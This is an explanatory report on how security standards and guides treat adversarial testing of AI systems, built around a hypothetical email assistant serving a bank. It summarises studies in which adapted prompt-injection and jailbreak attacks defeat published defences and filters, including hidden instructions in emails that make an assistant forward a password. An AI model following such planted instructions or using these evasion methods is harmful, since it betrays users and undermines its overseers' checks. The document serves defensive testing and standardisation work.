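ETSI's 2024 technical report on security testing comes closest to explaining why adaptation matters when it warns that a system might recognise the examples in a test. EN 304 223 does not turn this warning into a requirement. The draft prEN 18282 could still add one under its headings on attack selection and the attacker's knowledge.

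### How much adaptation changes the results

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For each defence, they adapted the attack they thought most likely to work. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of the twelve had reported rates near zero.

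Two of the defences rearrange or mark the text given to a model so that the model can tell the user's request from other people's writing. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore planted instructions, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%.

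The results most relevant to the email company are those for four filters that, like its own, screen text for attacks. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The attackers could see the filters' confidence scores, which someone who only sends emails usually can't. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but found that combining several didn't solve the problem.

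The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked agents across 40 challenges. Participants could see what the agent did after each submission but weren't told about the defences, so they could adapt only by trial and error. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. This doesn't show that a typical human tester would do better than the program, because it compares a crowd's combined results with those of one automated method.

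Some defences look better when measured by the share of submissions that succeeded. Against agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% with it. People could still beat MELON, but each submission was about 28 times less likely to work.

These rates are hard to compare, though. With a filter called PromptGuard, success rates rose for five of the six models, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%, probably because different people made different numbers of attempts with and without the filter. The prizes also rewarded short attacks, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variations after they had succeeded.

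Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures aren't necessarily comparable between defences, and they didn't try to measure how hard each defence is to break. In their main comparison, the adapted attacks fitted the defence better and also took far more effort than replaying a list, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Comparing attacks on MELON with and without knowledge of the defence gives a better idea of what that knowledge adds, although it covers only one defence.

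CAISI's agent-hijacking tests of January 2025 addressed part of this problem by measuring new attacks on tasks that had been held back while the attacks were developed. CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated environments in which an agent does office work, makes travel arrangements and performs similar tasks. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. A red team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in the office environment.

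The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they didn't depend on details of the office tasks. The team scored the attacks on unseen tasks, so it couldn't raise the rate by tuning an attack to each one. More preparation still went into the new attacks, and the model is now two years old, so the 81% doesn't show how vulnerable current assistants are. But a company that had tested only with the old attacks would have badly underestimated the risk at the time.

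*Adaptive Attacks Expose Superficial Defenses and User-Underspecification Limits in LLM Agents*, a more recent study, tested nine defences and five models with AutoDojo, an attacker that needs far fewer resources. AutoDojo makes a small number of queries and receives only success or failure as feedback. It succeeded much more often than fixed attacks against nearly every defence. One filter had stopped all the fixed attacks, but AutoDojo got past it 28% of the time overall and 64% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the content.

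This last result is directly relevant to the bank. An instruction to send a password looks out of place when an employee has asked the assistant to summarise a message, but it can look like part of the task when the employee has asked it to do whatever the message requests. Filters that look for suspicious wording then have little to detect. Some defences that restrict an agent's actions still offered protection, which supports OWASP's advice to limit what a deceived model can do.

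The study calls the attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* largely theoretical because it has full knowledge of the defence. That is fair for the strongest tests but overstated for the paper as a whole. Nasr and colleagues used gradients, which require access to the model's internals, against only one of the twelve defences, and their attack on MELON usually succeeded even without knowledge of how that defence worked.

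All of this evidence relies heavily on AgentDojo. The CAISI and AutoDojo tests extended it, and Nasr and colleagues used it for eight of their twelve defences. Results could differ in a real mail system, where employees might notice odd behaviour or the company might block a sender after several attempts. Even so, the findings are consistent enough that nobody should take a low success rate on a fixed list of attacks as evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts.

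### The case for fixed tests

ETSI's complaint that red teams' results are hard to compare is also a serious objection to adaptive tests. One laboratory might break the email assistant in 40% of scenarios and a less skilled one in 5%. The certificate would then depend on which laboratory the company hired, giving it a strong incentive to choose the less skilled one.

Fixed tests avoid this problem. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, present a draft jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an association of companies and researchers that develops shared tests for AI. For text models, it starts with 1,200 prompts in twelve categories of harm, and an automated evaluator judges whether each response is safe. A program then turns the prompts into attacks using well-known techniques, and the same evaluator judges the new responses. The main result is the difference:

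Resilience Gap = share of safe responses to ordinary prompts − share of safe responses under attack

If 95% of a model's responses are safe in ordinary use and 75% are safe under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. The gap alone can mislead, because a model with shares of 60% and 58% has a gap of only 2 points but is much less safe in both conditions. Goel and colleagues therefore report both shares as well as the gap.

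Because a fixed test uses the same techniques and evaluator for every model, a developer can compare versions. If the email company changes its language model and the gap grows, tougher attacks can't be the cause. A fixed test is also good evidence when attacks succeed. MLCommons found that none of 39 models had a jailbreak score equal to its safety rating. This shows, without further adaptation of the attacks, that those models have a problem with known attacks.

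A good score supports a weaker conclusion. Each text attack in version 0.5 uses a single message and comes from one of two widely known families. Goel and colleagues left out a third family, in which the attacker searches for effective wording. A small gap could mean that a model resists jailbreaks in general or that its developer trained it on these particular types, and the published scores don't show which.

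Customers can't use *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* to choose a product, because MLCommons tested open-weight models and did not name them. Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft.

NIST is also working on fixed tests. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a public draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft recommends practices for choosing and running a benchmark, and for analysing and reporting the results. CAISI considers automated benchmarks particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but says they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". It expects to produce more voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

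The draft could help the email company run its fixed tests properly, for example by making the conditions clear enough for someone else to repeat them, but it wouldn't make those tests adaptive. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, explicitly excludes safeguard and red-team testing, even where testers can automate it. This is a reasonable way to keep the document manageable, but it leaves companies with better guidance on the tests that are already easiest to repeat.

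### Fixing the procedure instead of the attacks

A standard can make adaptive tests more comparable without prescribing the attacks. It could require that every laboratory get the same description of the filter and the same access to it, start with the same published attacks, and revise those that fail. Every product would then face the same minimum set of attacks, as well as attacks aimed at its own weaknesses.

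CAISI's use of held-back tasks is an obvious candidate for such a procedure. Suppose the email company lists thirty ordinary requests, such as summarising the day's mail or finding an invoice. The laboratory could let its testers develop attacks on twenty of them and measure the success rate on the other ten. That rate would show whether an attack works on requests its author hadn't seen.

Good records would solve another part of the problem. Goel and colleagues list what an auditor should receive for their fixed benchmark, including the software versions, timestamped prompts and responses, and the attack configuration. The same records would suit an adaptive test. A second laboratory could resend the email that got through several times to check whether it still works, even if it might never have thought of that email itself. This makes successful attacks fairly easy to verify, but passes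 are harder because the second laboratory can't easily tell whether the product was strong or the first team was weak.

Automation can reduce the differences between teams. With AutoDojo, testers can start from the same attacks and apply the same program to any defended agent, although the final attacks will differ. Testers can also compare products by the cost of breaking them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, does this for four leading models under identical conditions, using the amount an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Costs in dollars are comparable even if the attackers used different prompts.

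Once an attack program becomes part of a standard, vendors will train their products to resist it. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target. They also found that attack programs sometimes earned high scores by exploiting the scoring rule without achieving what the attacker wanted. A laboratory would need to check the attacks scored as successful by hand and let its staff try attacks beyond those in the program.

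Testers would still differ in skill, but assessors could at least measure the differences. Laboratories in other fields analyse the same sample and compare their results. AI testers could do the same with a reference assistant that contains weaknesses known only to the organisers. If one laboratory finds nine of ten weaknesses and another finds two, the bank has good reason to distrust a pass from the second.

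Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defence robust and can only fail to show that it is broken. A certificate based on this view would read something like "This laboratory, knowing how the filter works, failed to get the password out of this version of the assistant." The bank could check that claim, unlike the broader "secure against prompt injection" that sales staff would probably prefer.

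## How much effort the simulated attacker may spend

A certificate that a laboratory failed to get the password out of the email assistant would tell the bank more if it stated how hard the laboratory had tried. The attacker's budget is the limit a test sets on the simulated attacker's effort. It has several dimensions:

- Size of the change: how far an altered input may differ from the original, such as three replaced words in an email.
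- Queries: how many emails the attacker may send, or how many texts they may run through the filter.
- Time: an afternoon, a month or longer.
- Computing power: a laptop, or enough rented hardware to run an automated search.
- Skill: an amateur copying published attacks, or several specialists.
- Access: a free account, a downloaded copy of the filter, or a view of its confidence scores.

A strict limit on one of these may do little to constrain the attacker if another is loose. An attacker who has downloaded the filter can try a million wordings on that copy and then send the bank a single email. If a test allows "ten queries", the report therefore needs to specify whether that limit covers only emails to the live system or also trials on a copy.

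The effort allowed to the simulated attacker is separate from the tester's own project budget. Planning under the 29119 series covers staff, schedule and the conditions for stopping, all of which limit the tester. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), the European Standard EN 17640, defines skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work in each task so that an evaluation fits a fixed schedule. It separately sets out a method for calculating attack potential, a measure of the effort an attack would take.

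A company could spend 50,000 euros on a test that simulates only an amateur attacker, if most of the money went on meetings and reports. Another could simulate a fairly capable attacker in a week by giving its testers the filter's confidence scores, which an outsider might need months to approximate.

### What 300 failures prove

Suppose every malicious email has the same chance p of working, and the outcome of one has no effect on the next. The chance that n emails all fail is then (1 − p)ⁿ. After seeing n failures, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, any p that would have made such a run less than 5% likely. The largest p that survives satisfies

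(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. After 300 attempts with no successes, the success rate could still be about 1% per attempt.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, an attacker with k attempts succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1% and k is 100, that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So the company could truthfully report that none of 300 test emails succeeded, and someone who sent the bank 100 emails could still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

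The same formulas show how large a test the bank would need. If it wants 95% confidence that an attacker with k attempts has at most a 5% chance overall, the number of consecutive failures has to be

n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58k

For an attacker with 100 attempts, the tester needs about 5,840 failed attempts. A program can send that many emails overnight, but few companies would pay specialists to write them. The required sample size depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so any sample size a standard sets without specifying the attacker's budget is arbitrary.

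All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, but an attacker learns from failures. Suppose their chance of success starts at 0.1% per email and doubles after every 20 attempts as they work out what the filter looks for. Over 100 attempts, they would have about a 46% chance of at least one success, compared with under 10% without the learning. A tester who sends 300 unrelated emails, without using the results of any to write the others, measures only the starting rate.

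The tester's attempts may also be too similar to each other. Three hundred emails made by slightly rewording ten templates could provide little more evidence than ten attempts, and ten straight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

### What the AI documents contain on effort

Most of the AI documents name the attacker's resources without giving amounts. For example, Vassilev and colleagues list query access as a capability that an attacker either has or lacks.

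In its 2024 report on security testing, ETSI grades the efficiency of attack techniques only as "low", "medium" or "high", which makes some grades hard to interpret. The Square Attack, which searches at random for a change that fools an image classifier, is graded "low" for query efficiency, but the paper that introduced it, which ETSI cites, has "query-efficient" in its title. Both descriptions can be right, since the paper may have compared the attack with others that also lack access to the model's internals, while ETSI's comparison includes attacks with full access.

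OWASP's guides deal mainly with the tester's effort. The AI Exchange recommends setting the number of attacks in advance, which prevents a company from stopping as soon as the results look good. But that number describes the size of the test, which can be very different from what an attacker would do. A thousand attacks on an agent might be one attempt at each of a thousand goals, while real attackers usually make many attempts at one goal. The metrics and statistical thresholds that interest OWASP for red teaming have the same problem, because a success rate can't be compared with a threshold unless both refer to the same number of attempts.

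The proposal for Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 excludes a minimum number of prompts, and the registered scope of the Part 7 draft doesn't mention the attacker's resources. The final texts could still require testers to report a budget, even if neither text sets one.

### Proofs within a limited change

ISO/IEC 24029, a series on the robustness of neural networks, is harder to fit into this pattern. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, an international standard from 2023, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of trying examples. The user defines a set of inputs, such as every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a certain amount, and checks whether the network's decision is the same for all of them.

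A robustness proof sets an exact limit on how much the simulated attacker may change an input, but no other limit. Within it, the attacker has unlimited time, queries, skill and computing power, because the proof covers every input they could find.

Suppose the company wants to know whether its filter still blocks a particular 100-word attack email after an attacker replaces up to three words, choosing from ten synonyms for each. There are

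1 + 100 × 10 + 4,950 × 10² + 161,700 × 10³ = 162,196,001

possible versions, where 4,950 and 161,700 are the numbers of ways to pick two and three words out of a hundred. At a thousand emails a second, a computer could check them all in about 45 hours. If the filter blocked every one, no attacker could succeed within that limit, and the rule of three would be irrelevant. With six replacements there would be about 1.2 quadrillion versions, and the same computer would need some 38,000 years. Formal methods try to avoid this by reasoning about the whole set at once, which works well for small networks but is much harder for large ones.

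The result is only as useful as the limit. The user chooses its size, and a vendor could choose one so small that its product is certain to pass. A small limit makes some sense for images, because the attacker may want a person to see nothing unusual. But a prompt injection doesn't have to resemble any earlier email, and the attacker can rewrite it from scratch. For the assistant as a whole, then, a robustness proof covers an attacker who has unlimited attempts but may change only a few words, and the bank is unlikely to face such an attacker.

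### Matching the red team to a real attacker

The most direct advice on attackers' budgets comes from NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). It covers large general-purpose models that people could misuse to cause serious harm, for example by developing weapons or breaking into computer networks. NIST released the second public draft in January 2025, took comments until 15 March, and does not appear to have issued a final version. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the guide as an active initiative as of August 2025.

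In the draft, NIST recommends comparing the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. If the team has less, the developer can give it more resources or make its task easier, for instance by granting extra access to the model or dividing a complex task into parts. The team should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would. NIST also suggests finding the least access the team needs to reach its goal, which can range from using the model through an API to having its code and parameters.

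The guide is for developers of the underlying models, but the email company could use the same method. Suppose the most relevant attacker is a fraud group that can assign two people to attack the bank for three months, and the company can afford two testers for two weeks, about a sixth of the attackers' time. The company could compensate by showing the testers the filter's scores and letting one of them start with emails that have already passed the filter, to concentrate on the language model.

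However, nobody knows how to compare these advantages. Access to the filter's scores might be worth ten hours of work or ten weeks, and NIST doesn't offer a way to find out. For tests of a model's capabilities, it advises evaluators to account for any remaining gap in resources when they interpret the results. It also suggests leaving a margin of safety, again of the developer's choosing, between the risk estimated before release and the risk expected in real use, partly because attackers may have more time and knowledge than the red team did.

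NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse describes three types of attacker outside governments: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. NIST proposes assessing each one's experience, available time, materials and ability to get around safeguards. Comparable profiles for email fraud would probably be easier to write, since banks see such attackers every day.

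NIST acknowledges that some organisations can't accurately simulate an attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge. That is a good reason to leave the amounts flexible, but these organisations can still report honestly what they used. In the draft, NIST asks developers to record each exercise's goal, the team's composition and expertise, and the resources, access and time it had. If the email company supplied such a record, the bank could judge whether two weeks was enough.

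| Document | What it contains on the attacker's effort | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues | Types of capability | None |
| TR 104 066 from ETSI | Grades for computing and query efficiency | None |
| EN 304 223 | No limit; controls on access rates as a defence | None |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Number of attacks and depth, from the tester's side | The tester decides |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8, proposal | Excludes a minimum number of prompts | None |
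| prEN 18282 | A heading on the attacker's knowledge, none on budget | Not settled |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A set of permitted inputs | The user decides |
| AI 800-1 from NIST, draft | Comparison of the red team with a real attacker | The developer decides |

### Attack potential in Common Criteria

Security evaluators have graded attackers for decades under Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating IT products such as smartcards. They follow the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), which has the same content as the corresponding standard, ISO/IEC 18045, according to Common Criteria's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024). ISO/IEC published a newer edition of that standard, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May 2026.

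*The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch* (Ruiz Gualda, 2009) explains that developers state how capable an attacker they assume, and evaluators test whether the product resists an attacker at that level. Evaluators rate an attack on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry association for secure devices, summarises the points for the first four. Time runs from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months. Expertise runs from 0 for a layman to 8 for a team of several kinds of experts, knowledge from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets, and opportunity from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access. Equipment can add as many as 9 points.

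The evaluator adds the points. A total below 10 means the attack needs only "Basic" attack potential, 10 to 13 means "Enhanced-Basic", 14 to 19 means "Moderate" and 20 to 24 means "High". A product resists attackers at a given level if every attack that works requires a higher level.

A reasonably skilled outsider with a trial account might take a few days to find a version of the fake invoice, with its hidden instruction to forward a password, that works against the assistant's present filter. If the company then improved the filter, kept its design confidential and blocked accounts that send suspicious mail, the attack would take an expert almost a month and require documents that the company shares only with partners.

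| Factor | Present filter | Improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 4 | 17 |
| Attack potential needed | Basic | Moderate |

With the present filter, the assistant fails at every level. With the improved filter, it resists attackers up to Enhanced-Basic, if there is no easier attack. The parties can more easily settle whether one success in 200 emails is a failure, because they can agree on a level beforehand and then argue about how to rate a particular attack.

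The level also limits what the evaluator looks at. In *Scheme note 22 vulnerability assessment*, FMV, the Swedish defence procurement agency, explains that an evaluation at level AVA_VAN.2 assures resistance to Basic attackers and doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. The evaluator reports remaining weaknesses only at Enhanced-Basic, one step above Basic. The bank would therefore not hear about the 17-point attack from an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, but it would know from the certificate that the evaluation excluded such attacks, which it couldn't learn from a bare statement that the company tested its product before deployment.

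The point system would need changes to suit AI well. No factor counts queries, so an attacker who sends ten emails in a week and one who sends a million can get the same score for time. The rating also assumes that an attack works reliably once found. A prompt injection may work one time in fifty, and the evaluator would have to convert the 49 failed attempts into time or opportunity.

Another difficulty is that attacks can be reused. Finding a jailbreak may take an expert weeks, but a beginner can copy it in a minute once someone posts it online. The smartcard method deals with this by scoring the discovery of an attack separately from its later use. GlobalPlatform gives up to 6 points for time spent on discovery and up to 10 for time spent on use, so an attack that is slow every time scores much higher than one that is slow only to discover. It warns that attacks on connected devices can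 spread on a catastrophic scale, and notes that these devices get regular updates while smartcards often can't be updated. Both points apply to an email assistant, where one good injection might work on every customer until the company changes the filter.

### Success rates by attempts and by hours

Some AI developers have begun to report results at several budgets. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the technical report that accompanied the model's release, Anthropic used a set of strong prompt injection attacks from Gray Swan and gave the share that succeeded within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The results for models with extended reasoning switched on were:

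| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |

These models are almost a year old, so the table is of little use for choosing one now, but it shows how much the results depend on the number of attempts. Depending on the number allowed, a vendor could describe the same model as resisting 95% of attacks or as failing more often than not. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro had nearly the same results after one attempt, but after 100, attacks had succeeded against Gemini in about four percentage points more cases.

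If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, but the table shows 63%. This is probably because targets differ. Some fail almost immediately and others resist every attempt, so applying the formula to an average single-attempt rate overstates the success rate over many attempts. CAISI found something similar in its agent-hijacking tests, where trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Neither the formula nor a single-attempt rate can replace a test with the relevant number of attempts.

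The UK AI Security Institute measures effort in expert time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests, to bypass each model's safeguards against biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

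A pass-or-fail test would have recorded both models as failures and hidden the improvement. Common Criteria's point system would have hidden it too, because 10 minutes and seven hours both fall in its lowest band for time. A scale for AI would need much finer steps at the bottom, at least until jailbreaks start to take months.

Hours of expert time are still a rough measure, because they depend on which experts the laboratory employs and what those experts learned from earlier models. Readers can also infer little about the rest of the market from a comparison of two models. But the email company would find "two specialists with access to the filter's scores needed nine hours" far more useful than "vulnerable". If the specialists gave up after 40 hours, the company could report 40 hours as a lower limit on the time people of that skill would need.

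### Leaving the numbers to sector profiles

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, give the best reason for general standards to leave thresholds open. AI is usually one component of a larger system, and that system determines how much error is tolerable. A miss rate that is fine in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They therefore want general, or "horizontal", standards to define processes, families of tests and the form of the evidence. Profiles for each sector would add the thresholds and operating conditions.

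Bisconti and Galisai think the general standards could still require confidence intervals, reports on how much results vary between runs, regularly updated collections of simulated threats, and adversarial tests by teams independent of the developers. Providers would also publish which functions their evaluation covered and which interactions they hadn't tested yet.

The argument is convincing for pass marks, because no committee can set one acceptable success rate for both a bank and a hobby club. It is weaker for the attacker's budget, which is part of both the measurement and the threshold. Bisconti and Galisai want independent laboratories to get similar results from the same test. A laboratory that allowed one attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 would have reported a success rate of 4.7%, while one that allowed 100 would have reported 63.0%. Unless the general standard at least requires both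 laboratories to state the number of attempts, the sector profile can't apply a threshold because the results aren't comparable.

Common Criteria show that the division of labour can work when the general part includes a scale. The methodology fixes the five factors and the meaning of the points, and specialists refine them for particular technologies. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* calls the general methodology technology-agnostic and suggests values and definitions for MILS, a type of system that keeps software components strictly separated. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, adds access to samples of the device as a factor. Sectors can then choose a level, as in ENISA's *SCSA Methodology* for assessing whole sectors, which uses attack potential to select security and assurance levels. The general AI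 documents have no scale or points for a profile to build on.

The refinements by EURO-MILS and ENISA are organized by technology rather than sector, which would probably suit the email assistant too. Banks, clinics and hobby clubs can all buy the same assistant, and getting an email past its filter takes about the same work for each customer, but attackers will think some customers are worth more effort than others. A technology profile could define how to count attempts and whether to include trials on a copy of the filter. The banking sector would then only have to decide whether its products should withstand 100 attempts or 10,000.

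Another reason to keep the numbers out of the general standard is that they can go out of date faster than a standard can be written. ISO/IEC's working group took five years to write TS 42119-2, while the time to a jailbreak in the UK institute's comparison changed 40-fold in six months. ENISA replaced its August 2023 guide to hardware devices with a second version in February 2025, but even with revisions every 18 months, a figure in expert hours could be out of date before the next one.

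A general standard could require testers to report results after fixed numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, along with the attacker's access, the testers' skill and the hours they spent. It would not define a passing result. The email company would have to run more tests than it does now, although it could automate most of the repetition. A hobby club could look at the result for 10 attempts. The bank, which has to expect persistent attackers, would start with the result for 1,000 and ask what happened with further attempts.

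## Human testers and automated testers

A company that has to report results after 1,000 attempts will probably automate most of them. Several standards and guides still recommend particular kinds of people for adversarial testing, such as independent specialists or teams from several professions. How much these people add depends on what they do during the test.

### What people do in a test

A person can have any of four roles:

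- Inventing attacks. Someone thinks of hiding an instruction in an invoice, or notices that the filter never reads the sender's name.
- Steering automated tools. Someone chooses the program, gives it goals and limits, and redirects it when it gets stuck.
- Judging outputs. Someone decides whether a phishing message is convincing, or whether a missing fraud warning was the attacker's work.
- Supplying expert knowledge of the harm. A payments specialist at the bank knows which altered invoice would get past the accounts department.

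Programs can already do part of this work. AutoDojo rewrites failed attacks automatically, and MLCommons uses an automated evaluator to judge responses. Knowledge of the harm is probably the easiest requirement to overlook, because a test can run without it. A team with no payments specialist might spend two weeks trying to steal passwords when most of the bank's losses come from changed account numbers.

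When people check the successes an automated judge reports, they can correct a success rate that is too high, but not one that is too low because the judge missed successes. Suppose a program sends the email assistant 10,000 emails and ten succeed. The judge misses two of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the failures, so it reports about 108 successes, only eight of them real. A person can read all 108 in a day and throw out the false alarms. But the two missed successes are among nearly 9,900 results marked as failures, and reading a random 500 of those would turn up at least one of them only about 10% of the time.

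Reading outputs can also be unpleasant when a test involves violent or abusive content. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares this work to content moderation, in which people remove harmful material from online platforms. It argues that automation should support human judgement rather than replace it, and that keeping people involved can protect their expertise and well-being. It also notes that red teaming has no standard definition of success, so someone has to decide what a program should count as success.

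### Human, independent and qualified

People who ask for "independent human experts" are asking for three separate things, which are that the tester is a person, has no stake in the result, and has shown that they can do the work. The engineer who built the email filter is human and very well qualified to attack it, but isn't independent. A student hired by the bank for an afternoon is human and independent, but probably not qualified. An attack program run by an outside laboratory could be independent in every way that matters to the bank, and more skilled than the student.

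If the laboratory lets the program write and revise all the emails and has two employees grade the results, it meets a contract's requirement for "human involvement in testing". It doesn't meet a requirement that people invent the attacks, unless the bank counts the people who wrote the program as the inventors. The report should therefore state who had each role.

A contractor who only runs a scanner serves the bank less well. The contractor loads 500 stored injection emails, starts the program and signs the printed report. The contractor is human, comes from outside the company and may hold a certificate in penetration testing. But nobody has invented an attack for this filter, since the scanner's developers wrote their emails without knowing about it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same point with the example of a physical break-in at a bank. Lockpicks help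 a red team test the locks, but could arouse suspicion if the team is trying to talk its way past the staff. A team whose tools don't match the bank's priorities can give the bank a false sense of security.

The categories also fit crowds poorly. Most participants in a public contest may have no formal qualifications, yet a few hundred of them can find attacks that a small team of professionals would miss. Organisers can't know in advance who will succeed, so checking everyone's credentials would serve little purpose.

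### What the standards and guides ask of testers

In EN 304 223, ETSI recommends independent security testers "with technical skills relevant to their AI systems", but the standard's list of terms doesn't define "independent". The company could argue that a separate department qualifies, and the bank could reply that only an outside firm does. The provision doesn't specify how many testers the company needs, how skilled they should be or how long they should work. It also doesn't explicitly require human testers, although its wording clearly implies them.

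ETSI's companion guide, TR 104 128, favours external testers. In its example of a hospital-style chatbot, accredited external penetration testers include OWASP's Top 10 in their work. The fraud detector's testers add relevant items from OWASP's AI Exchange. The supplier of a commercial language model also hires "reputable red team testers", and the small organisation with an open model looks for volunteer experts and pays for professionals if it can afford to.

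"Accredited" is the easiest term in these examples to check, but ETSI doesn't specify an accreditation. The guide's reading list for this provision includes CHECK, a British government scheme for approving penetration testers. Such a scheme gives some assurance that a tester can break into a conventional network. That skill is useful for attacking the assistant's mail server, but less useful for writing an email that fools a language model. ETSI seems aware of the difference, since it asks for testers with AI expertise and warns that companies without independent testing can miss flaws that take specialised knowledge to find.

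The working draft of ISO/IEC's Part 7 on red teaming reportedly defines an AI red team as a group of people of varied backgrounds. If the published version keeps this definition, a program running alone wouldn't count as a red team, and neither would a single expert, but two beginners with degrees in different fields might.

OWASP's quick-start procedure describes the team by profession. *OWASP Red Teaming*, a blog post from the testing software company Promptfoo, suggests including more people. It gives the example of Air Canada, which was held liable for advice its chatbot gave a customer. The airline's legal and public relations staff would presumably have wanted to be consulted beforehand. Such staff would mostly contribute knowledge of the harm and wouldn't improve the attacks on the filter.

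In February 2026 OWASP published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, a buyers' guide that covers both testing firms and automated tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP treats human verification of severe findings as a core expectation. Good signs include tests that others can reproduce and customised work that produces new findings. Bad signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work and promises of one-click testing or complete coverage.

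This guides a buyer better than a job title does, because it concerns what the vendor can do. The bank could ask each vendor for a past finding that wasn't in any published attack collection. But the criteria still leave much to the bank's judgement. Verifying severe findings also doesn't reveal successful attacks that an automated judge missed.

NIST AI 600-1, the 2024 generative AI supplement to NIST's general AI risk management framework, describes four kinds of red team. The first consists of members of the general public, who test a model as its ordinary users and draw on their own experience. This works better with large groups. The second consists of experts in a relevant field, such as medicine or cybersecurity. The third combines the two, for example by having experts check or improve prompts that the public wrote. The fourth combines a generative AI system with people, who may or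 may not be specialists. NIST notes that this can cost less than using people alone, and that people and AI systems may be better at bringing out different types of harm.

AI 600-1 therefore doesn't treat automated testing as inferior. In the passage Promptfoo quotes, it links the quality of the results to the team's background and expertise. It also recommends demographically and professionally diverse teams to find flaws in different settings, but doesn't specify a team size, level of expertise or number of hours.

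NIST had good reason to describe several kinds of red-teaming, because practice varied widely. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (2024), who reviewed red-teaming exercises to help NIST develop guidelines, found teams made up of subject experts, random samples of community members, or language models. Time, access and computing power varied with the type of team. The researchers also found that vague goals, apparently meant to encourage exploration, could lead testers to concentrate on risks that were easy to explore. Hiring more skilled testers wouldn't necessarily fix this if nobody tells them which risks concern the organization.

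The Japan AI Safety Institute addressed the shortage of skill more directly, by writing a practical guide for testers. It had published a guide to red-teaming methods in September 2024, but considered that planning and conducting attacks took so much expertise that testers needed more practical guidance as well. It based the new guide on what it learned from red-teaming a language-model system that retrieves documents. Detailed instructions can help a less experienced team do competent work, but they don't cover what to try when every suggestion in the guide fails.

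### The stricter rules for testing banks

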